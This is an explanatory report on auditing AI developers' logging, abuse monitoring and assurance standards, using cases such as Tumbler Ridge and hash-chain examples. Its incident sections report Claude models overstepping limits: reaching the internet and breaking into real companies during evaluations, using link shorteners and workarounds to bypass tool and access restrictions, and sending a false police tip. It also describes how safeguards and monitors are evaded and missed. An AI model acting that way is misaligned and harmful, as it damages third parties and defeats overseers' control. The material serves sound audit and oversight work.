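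A log can also record an action but omit details that an investigator needs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages for them. A log that kept only the requested address would show the shortening service but not the site behind it. The auditor's test actions should therefore include some indirect ones, such as requesting a page through a shortened link.

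A log has integrity if nobody can alter or delete an entry without leaving a trace. To test this, the auditor asks the administrator with the widest permissions to try to change a test entry, then checks whether the system blocked or recorded the change. Testing an ordinary employee's account would show little, since the people who run the logging system are best able to hide something.

Attribution means that each log entry can be traced to the person or AI agent responsible. Suppose 26 engineers can log in to the account that runs training jobs. The auditor asks two of them and an agent to perform the same harmless action through that account, then asks the security team to identify from the logs who performed each one. If the team can't, an entry showing that the account copied the model weights wouldn't identify which engineer or agent did it. For an agent, the entries should identify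 the model version and the person who started the task, even when one agent has handed the work to another. Records that an agent writes about its own actions need corroboration from a system the agent does not control.

Retention is how long the developer keeps its records. Gomez and colleagues give an example audit finding in which data was deleted before investigators needed it. This can happen even if staff follow the deletion schedule, because the retention period it sets may be too short. The auditor asks, without warning, for the oldest record that should still exist and checks that it opens and is complete. The auditor can also compare the schedule with how long past incidents took to discover. If a developer deletes transcripts after 30 days but usually discovers incidents after 70, most of its investigations will start after the relevant transcripts are gone. The auditor should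 also check that staff can suspend deletion as soon as an investigation begins, including for copies that suppliers hold.

The best way to test whether logs are usable in an investigation is to run a drill. The auditor asks the security team a question whose answer the auditor already knows, such as which outside websites any model contacted on 12 March, and measures how long the team takes and how much it misses. Even complete logs can be hard to use if two systems' clocks show different times, the same person has a different account name in each system, or only one engineer knows how to search them.

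### How a hash chain exposes alteration

A developer can make later changes to a log detectable with a hash chain. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), entry *i*)

*H* is the hash function, and *h*(0) is a fixed starting value. Changing an entry changes its hash and all the later ones, because each hash feeds into the next.

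In a toy version that can be worked out by hand, the software turns each entry into a number. *H* multiplies the previous hash by 37 and the entry's number by 91, adds the results and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 0. An administrator later rewrites the second entry to read "Ben opens the user guide", which changes its number from 875 to 640.

| Original entry | Number | Hash | Number after the change | Hash after the change |
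|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana gives Ben access to the weights | 412 | 492 | 412 | 492 |
| 2. Ben copies the weights | 875 | 829 | 640 | 444 |
| 3. Ana removes Ben's access | 130 | 503 | 130 | 258 |

The original second hash is 829, the last three digits of 37 × 492 + 91 × 875 = 97,829. After the change, the sum is 76,444 and the hash is 444. The third entry is unchanged, but its hash changes from 503 to 258. An auditor who wrote down 503 when the log was genuine can recompute the chain and see that something has changed.

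If there were only 1,000 possible hashes, a forger could easily find a false entry that also produced 503. Real hash functions are designed to make this search infeasible. SHA-256, a common one, has about 10^77 possible values.

The protection depends on keeping the latest hash where the developer cannot change it. The administrator who rewrote the second entry can also recompute the rest of the chain so that every hash fits its entry. Deleting the third entry also leaves a consistent chain, which ends in 829. Only an outsider who holds the original last hash, 503, can detect either change. If the developer sends the latest hash to the auditor at midnight, an administrator has until then to rewrite the day's entries undetected.

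A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If Ben copies the weights from a backup server that keeps no log, the chain stays intact. A chain also preserves entries that were false when written, such as one that names Ana for something Ben did. Ozturk and Aydiner similarly note that a complete, signed and verifiable record may describe an AI answer that is wrong. An auditor who has verified a chain therefore still needs the tests of coverage and attribution.

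### Records that nobody had read

A log is of little use unless someone reads it in time. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic reviewed the records of its cybersecurity tests. It found that on three occasions, models that were supposed to attack practice targets had reached the internet and broken into real companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed until that week.

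Anthropic later acknowledged that it had watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If three transcripts contain a break-in and the developer reviews a random 5% of all transcripts, it has a 14% chance of seeing at least one of the three.

The July review covered about 141,000 transcripts, but that set was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI-assisted search to find evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access, and the search missed some. Staff found the missing evaluations in August while gathering transcripts for METR. They included a fourth break-in, from January.

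Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. A person reading one a minute would need about 77 working years, so an automated reviewer was the only practical choice. The search found the four known break-ins again and no others as serious. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the search misses little, because a search that caught only 47% of break-ins would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew about these four beforehand, and unfamiliar incidents might be harder to find. An auditor could get a better estimate by planting transcripts of many different kinds of incident and counting how many the search missed.

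In October, Anthropic reported less serious cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Claude had submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The company said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact, and it notified each agency involved.

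In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude submitted the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police learned of it nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

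An auditor should measure the two periods separately because a developer shortens the first by searching its records more often and the second by deciding in advance who must be told and how soon.

The police also had a record of the tip. After Anthropic told them about it, they found it among the website's submissions, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). This is useful corroboration because the developer does not control the police's records. It also shows the limits of relying on outsiders to report problems, since the tip had been in the website's records for more than eleven weeks.

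A reviewer who read the transcript sooner could still have missed the tip if they looked only for breaches of Claude's instructions. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by ABC News, those instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. A search for every form sent to a real website would have been more likely to find the tip. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

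Most outsiders have had to rely on Anthropic's account of what its records contain. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained to Anthropic in September that it had not released the logs he had requested after the July disclosures, or answered his question about how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised environment. To answer that question, a developer needs logs that cover all internal use and a definition of what counts as acting outside the authorised environment. Anthropic said in its August account that it had extended its monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use, so an auditor would need to ask which forms are still not covered.

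### Keeping records and protecting privacy

Investigators want full transcripts, but these are also the records users have most reason to want deleted, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and companies paste in contracts and unreleased code. A large store of such conversations is also a target for thieves. EU data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it for a stated purpose, so a developer cannot keep everything just in case an auditor asks.

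One partial solution is to keep different records for different lengths of time. A history of configuration changes contains little about customers, so a developer can keep it for years. It might delete transcripts after a few weeks unless a filter has flagged them. The filter's log then becomes more important, because a conversation that the filter wrongly passes will be deleted with the rest.

Deletion also complicates a hash chain, because nobody can recompute the chain once some of the text is gone. The developer can avoid this by hashing each entry separately and building the chain from those hashes. It can then delete a customer's text without breaking the chain, as long as it keeps the hash. If the text is short or predictable, somebody could guess it and check the guess against the hash, so the software should add a random number to each entry before hashing it and delete that number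 along with the text.

Auditors can often do their work without taking away copies of the logs. Gomez and colleagues discuss ways to manage auditors' access to sensitive information, including tiered access, "clean room" environments and access that expires. For many tests, an auditor can supply a query, watch the developer's staff run it and see only the totals and a few sampled entries.

Some business customers insist on zero-retention contracts, which require the developer to delete their inputs and the model's outputs once it has returned the answer, apart from any exceptions in the contract. An auditor can test compliance by sending a request that contains an unusual phrase and later searching the developer's storage for it, including backups and error reports. The search should find nothing if the developer has complied. Zero retention also prevents anyone from investigating what these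 customers did with the model. Anthropic went back to the raw transcripts after the fault on its contractor platforms, which it could not have done if the fault had affected zero-retention traffic.

If the contract allows, the developer can check each exchange before deleting it and keep only the result. But nobody can then repeat the check if it turns out to be faulty. Ozturk and Aydiner, for example, found that the software scoring one of their experiments had accepted false matches, but they could not rescore the answers because the original outputs were unavailable.

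Asking the model the same questions again may not recreate its answers. Ozturk and Aydiner cite an experiment in which researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a model one prompt 1,000 times at a setting meant to remove randomness and got 80 different answers. After they changed the underlying software, all 1,000 answers were identical. An auditor can't assume that a commercial service runs this way.

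Auditors who report a conclusion about misuse should state how much traffic left no transcript. If zero-retention customers account for 20% of requests, a review of every stored transcript covers only 80% of requests.

### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets minimum logging duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems.

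These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postpones that date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

The articles leave much to the auditor's judgement, since they do not require a hash chain, an outside copy of the logs or a test of coverage. They also apply to high-risk systems rather than to a developer's internal tests of a general-purpose model, so they would not have required Anthropic to keep the transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations. Even if they had, keeping them for six months would not have been long enough for the break-in of January 2026, which the company discovered in August.

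## Auditing abuse monitoring

A complete log of harmful use protects people only if someone acts on it in time. Brundage and colleagues name intentional misuse as one of four kinds of risk that audits of leading AI companies should cover. The monitoring meant to catch misuse is hard to audit because staff's detailed records of the cases they handled don't include the ones they never noticed.

### From a session to a closed account

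OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT for abuse. Automated tools, including classifiers and blocklists, flag conversations that may break the rules. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context and dismiss it, close the account or pass it on. If a case suggests serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further using structured criteria, and it tells the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal the company's decisions.

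Each step should leave a record that an auditor can test.

| Step | Record it should leave | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Usage enters | Sessions per route, and which routes the monitor covers | Whether the totals match the servers' own counters |
| Classifiers flag | Score, classifier version, threshold, time | Who changed the threshold, and why |
| Software ranks the cases | Priority and time spent waiting | Cases that someone closed unread |
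| People review | What the reviewer saw, the decision and the reason | Whether a second reviewer independently decides the same |
| Staff warn the user or close the account | Notice sent, time access ended, linked accounts, any appeal | Whether access ended on every product |
| Staff refer the case to others | Criteria, decision-maker, disagreements, material sent | Cases that fell just short of referral |
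| Engineers update the safeguards | The change and the case that prompted it | Whether the new version catches the original case |

The auditor has to read these records together. Suppose reviewers fall behind, and a manager raises the score at which the classifier flags a session. The team then gets fewer flags and can again review each one within a day, so the review records improve even though the monitor catches less abuse.

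### Four measures and a base-rate problem

A monitor's coverage, like a log's, is the share of use that it captures. Recall is the share of examined abusive sessions that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are abusive. Time to action is the time from the first abusive session to the step that stops the abuse.

Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are abusive. Its classifier detects 90% of the abusive sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

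| | Abusive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 10,000 | about 10,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only 90 of the classifier's 10,090 flags are correct, a precision of 0.9%. Precision is this low despite the classifier's apparent accuracy because harmless sessions outnumber abusive ones by about 100,000 to one. At five minutes a flag, reading them all would take 105 people a full working day. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million harmless sessions.

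Suppose the developer reports that staff reviewed every flag within a day. An auditor can confirm this from the queue and find no exceptions. But the claim concerns only the first row of the table, so it leaves out the 10 abusive sessions that the classifier missed and any traffic that it never examined. If another 50 abusive sessions a day came through an unmonitored tool, the developer would be catching 90 of 150, or 60%, and the review records would be the same.

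Cases can also be missed after the classifier has flagged them. If staff can review only 2,000 flags a day, and the ranking puts 80 of the 90 real cases among those 2,000, the other ten go unread. If reviewers then recognise nine in ten of the cases they read, 72 of the original 100 lead to action. A developer that quotes the classifier's 90% as its success rate therefore overstates the share of cases it acts on.

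An auditor learns more by slipping known abusive cases into the queue and counting how many the reviewers recognise than by checking how often the reviewers are right. Overall accuracy does not help much because a reviewer who dismissed all 10,090 flags without reading them would be right 99.1% of the time.

A developer can easily understate its time to action. If it measures from when the abuse was flagged rather than when it began, it can report one day for abuse that had gone on for a month. Any average also omits undetected cases, which may have been running longest.

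Recall also depends on whether the developer counts sessions or accounts. OpenAI notes that a message may look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern across conversations. If each abusive session had an independent 90% chance of being flagged, an account with five of them would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping notice. Real misses aren't independent, since whatever got past the classifier once will probably get past it again. The auditor should ask for recall by account and by session, measured separately.

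### Tests that reach the misses

To measure recall, an auditor needs abusive sessions that the auditor knows about and the monitoring team does not. The auditor can create them by opening test accounts on each route into the model, using them to send requests that clearly break the rules, and following each of these seeded cases to the end. Someone outside the monitoring team needs a list of the test accounts so that nobody reports an auditor to the police.

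If the monitor catches 90 of 100 seeded cases, its true recall on cases of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. Recall could still be much lower in one category of abuse. With 25 cases in each of four categories, the monitor could reach 90 by catching every case in three categories and only 15 in the fourth. The auditor should therefore report recall for each category separately. The auditor should also write some cases without using the developer's own examples, though seeded cases still measure recall only on abuse that the auditor thought of.

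Reading real sessions that the monitor did not flag could reveal abuse that nobody had thought of, but random samples are nearly useless for this. In the example, 10 of almost 10 million sessions are abusive. A random sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including at least one of them, and raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 2.6 million. The auditor has to read sessions that the monitor is more likely to have missed, such as those that scored just below the threshold, or earlier sessions from accounts that the developer later closed. A slower and more capable model can also search a larger share of the traffic and pass suspicious sessions to people.

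The re-review should be blind, with flagged and unflagged sessions mixed together and unlabeled, because reviewers who know that the classifier passed a session will tend to pass it too. If they find six misses, the developer has missed at least six, but the auditor can't extrapolate from that number to the rest of the traffic. The method also intrudes on users' privacy, since reviewers must read conversations that gave no cause for suspicion.

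Outside reports are a third source. Suppose victims, police and other companies report 40 cases in a quarter that prove genuine, and the monitor had already flagged 28 of them. That suggests a recall of 70%. If monitoring produced 280 confirmed cases in the same quarter, the estimated total is

280 × 40 / 28 = 400

so about 120 cases escaped the monitor, and outsiders found only 12 of those. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, from the share of marked animals in a second catch. The estimate assumes that outsiders and the monitor find cases independently. In practice outsiders mostly notice abuse that did visible damage, and the monitor may be better or worse at catching that kind than at catching failed attempts.

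Dates matter in this comparison, because a flag raised after an outside tip is not a success for the monitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led the company to a much larger operation promoting a supposed think tank. OpenAI closed a cluster of ChatGPT accounts. An auditor would want to know whether the monitor had flagged any of those accounts before the inquiry began.

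### Tumbler Ridge and the rules for referral

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that software detected the account in June 2025 and that reviewers considered both whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They closed the account but did not refer it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed OpenAI had contacted them after the shooting.

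On this account, most of the monitoring process worked. The monitor covered the session, the software flagged it, people read it, and the account was removed the same month. An auditor who sampled such cases for operating effectiveness might well have recorded no exception. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026) reports that OpenAI's threshold for referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The attack was eight months away, so reviewers may have applied that rule correctly, and if anything failed, it was the design of the rule.

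Some evidence suggests the case was close. The law firm Edelson, in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to call the police. Edelson is an interested party, but the report gives auditors a reason to ask for records of the review. An auditor can also give the same past cases to several reviewers separately and measure how often they agree. Frequent disagreement would mean that the outcome depends on which reviewer handles the case.

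OpenAI says that it had begun revising its criteria some months before the letter. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that the company would refer the account under the new rules. The company made that judgement after the shooting, when it knew the outcome. A fairer test would hide the June 2025 case among similar old ones, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and ask reviewers who don't recognise the case to apply the new criteria. The auditor would also count how many of the other cases they refer.

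That second number matters because a looser rule also sends the police to people who were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose a developer closes 5,000 accounts a year over violent content, and five belong to future attackers. Referring all 5,000 to the police would include those five and 4,995 others, some of whom were writing fiction. An auditor can measure this trade-off but has no professional basis for settling it. That is a question for legislators and courts, and a case is now before the courts. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, reports that the province and the local school board have sued the company over its failure to warn the police. The claims are unproven, and no court has yet applied a duty to warn to an AI company.

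OpenAI also had a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but it discovered the attacker's second account only after her name became public. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, writes that she kept using ChatGPT after the ban. An audit that only confirmed the closure of her first account would have missed this. To test the detection system, an auditor has to try to return after a ban. O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders and periodic reviews of the automated system's thresholds, and an auditor could check both.

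Outsiders have had trouble checking the company's account. The Canadian Press (2026), in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked in February for OpenAI's policies and its products' interactions with the attacker. The commissioner's office says OpenAI did not comply. It opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the material. OpenAI is challenging the order in court. Meanwhile, an American journalist published some of the conversations. Canada's federal government said they raised serious questions, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*.

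OpenAI has since disclosed that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests. The number could reflect better detection, a looser referral rule or more users. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not listed the metrics it will contain. Useful metrics would include how many cases reviewers considered for referral, and how many people who later carried out attacks had accounts that OpenAI had already closed.

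Auditors also need to check what a referral contains. Rijo describes a Brazilian man accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil, and the man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If the developer keeps an exact copy of what it sent, an auditor can judge whether the police got enough context to assess the threat.

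### Joining red-team results, monitoring and bans in one argument

Seeded cases show how often a monitor detects ordinary abuse, while red-teaming shows how much effort a determined person needs to get past the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could combine such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases that rest on a model's inability to do harm from those that rest on safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume that the model is capable of harm, so their argument depends entirely on the safeguards.

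The hypothetical developer worries about novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer trains the model to refuse, screens requests and answers with classifiers, checks customers' identities, closes accounts, pays for reports of weaknesses and retrains its safeguards daily on the weaknesses it finds.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would need. Paid red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each person obtains and how long it takes. The developer does not enforce bans during this work, because constant interruptions would make the results erratic. Instead, it tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to get a new working account to their totals. A separate team measures that time. If a red-teamer needs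 40 hours, would have been banned six times, and each new account takes five hours, the total is 70 hours.

The next step turns effort into risk. In simplified notation, the expected harm per year is

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards lower the risk by adding time. If 30 days of work with an unprotected model gives a certain chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes another 20 days, a novice needs 50 days to reach the same chance.

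Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year, and each one who completes the work has a 10% chance of success. If the work takes 30 days with an unprotected model and half of the novices would persist that long, the result is one success a year. If it takes 50 days with the protected model and only a fifth would persist, the result is 0.4 successes a year. If 0.3 successes a year would have happened without any AI, the model adds 0.7 a year without safeguards and 0.1 with them. The developer compares the added harm with a limit set in advance.

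Red-teaming continues after release, because many more people are then looking for weaknesses. The developer commits to fixing a problem or restricting access within a month of seeing risk rise towards the limit. In one simulation, Clymer and colleagues suppose a method of defeating all the safeguards suddenly becomes public. Risk takes three months to pass the limit, so responding within a month seems fast enough. The one-month deadline and the numbers in the simulation are illustrative.

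Two claims in this argument depend on process evidence, that the developer will respond within the month and that the safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support both mainly by citing the developer's own policies, which an auditor would want to test. The auditor can look up when staff learned of each earlier weakness and when they fixed it. If two of the last ten fixes took longer than a month, the first claim is already doubtful. The month also starts only when the developer identifies the problem, so if the developer takes ten weeks to notice it and four to respond, the three months have passed. On the second claim, Clymer and colleagues observe that nobody outside the developer seems likely to remove the safeguards. But on Anthropic's contractor platforms, an internal setting switched the filters off for eleven months.

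Red-team results also depend on monitoring when they include time lost to bans. Adding 30 hours for six bans is justified only if the live monitor would have caught the red-teamer six times and each new account takes five hours to get. If seeded tests show that the monitor catches half as many cases as the developer assumed, the total falls from 70 hours to about 55. If banned users can return in minutes, it falls close to 40.

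Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is better than no model. They also say the argument is hard to make where a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, or where harm follows within days. In those cases, a monitor that acts after the user has received the answer offers little protection, so safety depends more on blocking the answer.

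### What threat reports can prove

Developers publish accounts of abuse they have found and stopped, such as Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), attackers manipulated Anthropic's coding tool in September 2025 to try to break into about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some attempts succeeded. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts, notified affected organisations, shared its findings with governments and added new classifiers.

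The report is good evidence that such attacks happen and that Anthropic's staff can find one. It also shows that detection came too late for some victims. It cannot support the statement in Anthropic's summary that its safety measures are "generally effective", because that depends on how many similar campaigns went undetected. An auditor could learn more about this campaign from four dates: the first malicious session, the first flag, the first closed account and the first warning to a victim.

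Longer reports also don't show what share of operations Anthropic detected. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, lists Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 in its entry on the espionage report (2025) and attaches 37 group labels to it. If those were 37 separate operations, the published cases would be consistent with a total of about 41 if Anthropic detected 90% of operations, or 370 if it detected 10%.

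For the same reason, a rise in cases from one report to the next may mean more abuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish. A reader also cannot rank developers by the number of cases they report, since the developer that reports the most may have the best monitoring. A developer that reports none may have had no abuse or may not have looked for it.

Larger counts have the same problem. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material. An auditor could check a sample of these reports for accuracy, but that would measure precision at most. Measuring recall requires tests for the cases that monitoring missed.

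Threat reports are more useful when they include something outsiders can verify. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reproduces a message that a scam network posted in reply to a Facebook user. Another company or a researcher can search for such messages and may find related accounts that OpenAI missed. An auditor with access to the underlying files can also check how each case began. If most began with outside tips, the developer's own monitor is weaker than the reported successes suggest.

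### Use that the developer cannot see

All these tests concern traffic that reaches the developer. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer receives no sessions to monitor, has no account to close and cannot force an update. Monitoring of the developer's own service, however good, covers none of this private use.

Resale also hides users. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, attributes the lower costs of attacks largely to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A reseller buys access to a model and sells it on. The developer may still see every request, but hundreds of people can appear as one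 customer, or one person's requests can be spread over many accounts. Both obscure the patterns that reviewers rely on. When the developer closes an account, the reseller can move its customers to another.

When a cloud company lawfully resells access to a model, it may run the model on its own servers and hold the customer's name, while the developer supplies the classifiers. A flag can then go unread even if each company's own procedures are sound. The auditor therefore needs to find out which company sees the text, which one reviews flags and which one can end access, and then run a seeded case through that route.

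Seeded cases still work for zero-retention customers, provided that the developer keeps the classifier's result. Blind re-review and searches for earlier abuse after an outside report do not work, because the developer no longer has the text.

Monitoring can push abuse out of the developer's view. If a developer closes a thousand accounts and flags then fall by half, the users may have given up or moved to a reseller or an open-weight model. The developer's records look the same either way, so an auditor should report coverage as a share of the developer's own traffic and seek evidence of abuse elsewhere from police and security agencies.

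## Standards, laws and pledges that set the audit criteria

An auditor who finds that a developer's monitoring catches 60% of abusive sessions cannot call that good or bad until somebody has decided how much it should catch. Auditors call such benchmarks criteria. The international assurance standard ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors with the same evidence would reach much the same result. For example, changing "staff review flags promptly" to "staff review urgent flags within 24 hours" makes the criterion reliable, because auditors could disagree about what counts as prompt.

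Audit criteria for AI developers come from accountants' professional bodies, standards organisations, legislators and, very often, the developers themselves. Few schemes cover data collection, access, logging and abuse monitoring together, and most let the developer decide how strict its controls should be.

### SOC 2 reports

Business customers commonly ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls. The criteria come from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, and cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Every report covers security, and the supplier's management chooses whether to add any of the other four.

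A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, usually three to twelve months. If a developer introduced a sound two-person rule for access to its weights on 29 September, it could get a clean Type 1 report dated 30 September, even if staff ignored the rule from October onwards. A Type 2 report has to describe the auditor's tests and any exceptions, so a careful reader can find missed approvals even when the auditor's opinion is favourable.

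Management also writes the system description and decides what the system includes. A developer could describe its public service and leave out the platform on which contractors rate its models. If the filters on that platform were off all year, a clean report on the public service would still be accurate. The description can also leave out a cloud supplier's controls, in which case the reader needs the supplier's own report.

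SOC 2 works best for access and logging. Its security criteria deal with intruders and failures, so they don't cover a customer who uses a model to plan a crime. Its privacy criteria deal with how a company collects personal information, but not with whether the company had the right to copy a book.

The AICPA published draft changes in October 2026. According to Umesh, the changes add AI governance, model monitoring, data poisoning, prompt manipulation and the management of training data. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. The new version would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies could adopt it earlier. The additions are "points of focus", which are guidance under the present criteria. An auditor considers them but need not test each one, so a report under the new version might still contain little about training data.

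### ISO certificates

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation runs part of its work. ISO 27001 covers information security. The organisation decides which part of its business the certificate will cover, assesses the risks there, reviews a catalogue of 93 controls and justifies any it leaves out. The catalogue includes access restrictions, logging and monitoring for unusual activity. A certification body audits the result, issues a three-year certificate and returns for a shorter check each year. Unlike a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the certificate does not list the tests or the exceptions.

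ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the approach of ISO 27001 to AI. Its catalogue of controls includes recording where data came from, keeping event logs and monitoring systems in operation, so it covers data collection better than ISO 27001. It has no detailed requirements for catching abusive customers, so a company would add those based on its own risk assessment.

Another standard, ISO 42006, governs the certification bodies, including the competence of their auditors. It was published in 2025, after the first certificates were issued. ANAB, which accredits certification bodies in the United States, granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation in September 2024, according to the American audit firm Sensiba.

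None of these standards certifies a model. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article for IT auditors, uses the example of an invented lender, SmartLoan, whose AI system scores loan applicants. Suppose SmartLoan's system wrongly rejects 2% of the applicants who would have repaid, and a rival's rejects 20%. Both companies can hold an ISO 42001 certificate if they have assessed the risk, documented the error rate they will tolerate, assigned someone to monitor errors and held the required reviews, because the standard lets each company set its own tolerable rate. Either could also replace its model the following week and keep the certificate if it followed its own procedure for changes.

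Compact explains that ISO 42001 suits audits of process evidence on governance, data quality and human oversight. To assess how SmartLoan's system behaves, the auditor also has to test it with difficult or misleading applications and check whether it treats similar applicants alike. Compact concludes that ISO 42001 and ISO 42006 alone cannot give the assurance that the EU's AI Act requires. But it argues that auditors can start this work now, using ordinary IT audit methods and professional judgement.

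The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) offers more specific guidance for companies that train models. It accompanies the alliance's catalogue of AI controls and gives auditors procedures for judging whether a developer has implemented them. Auditors can also use these procedures in audits under other schemes, but no developer has to accept them.

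### AIUC-1 and the joint offering with SOC 2

A newer scheme adds tests of the product. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint offering, which they describe as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) says the offering includes technical tests of the agents, repeated every quarter. Desai runs Schellman, an accounting firm that sells such assessments.

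According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC-1 covers security, safety, reliability, data privacy and accountability. Schellman says AIUC provides certification, auditing and insurance for agents, and names the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE as partners in developing the standard. Because an insurer loses money when an agent it has insured causes a covered loss, AIUC has a reason to set strict tests, but it also earns money from certification and so has a reason to keep customers.

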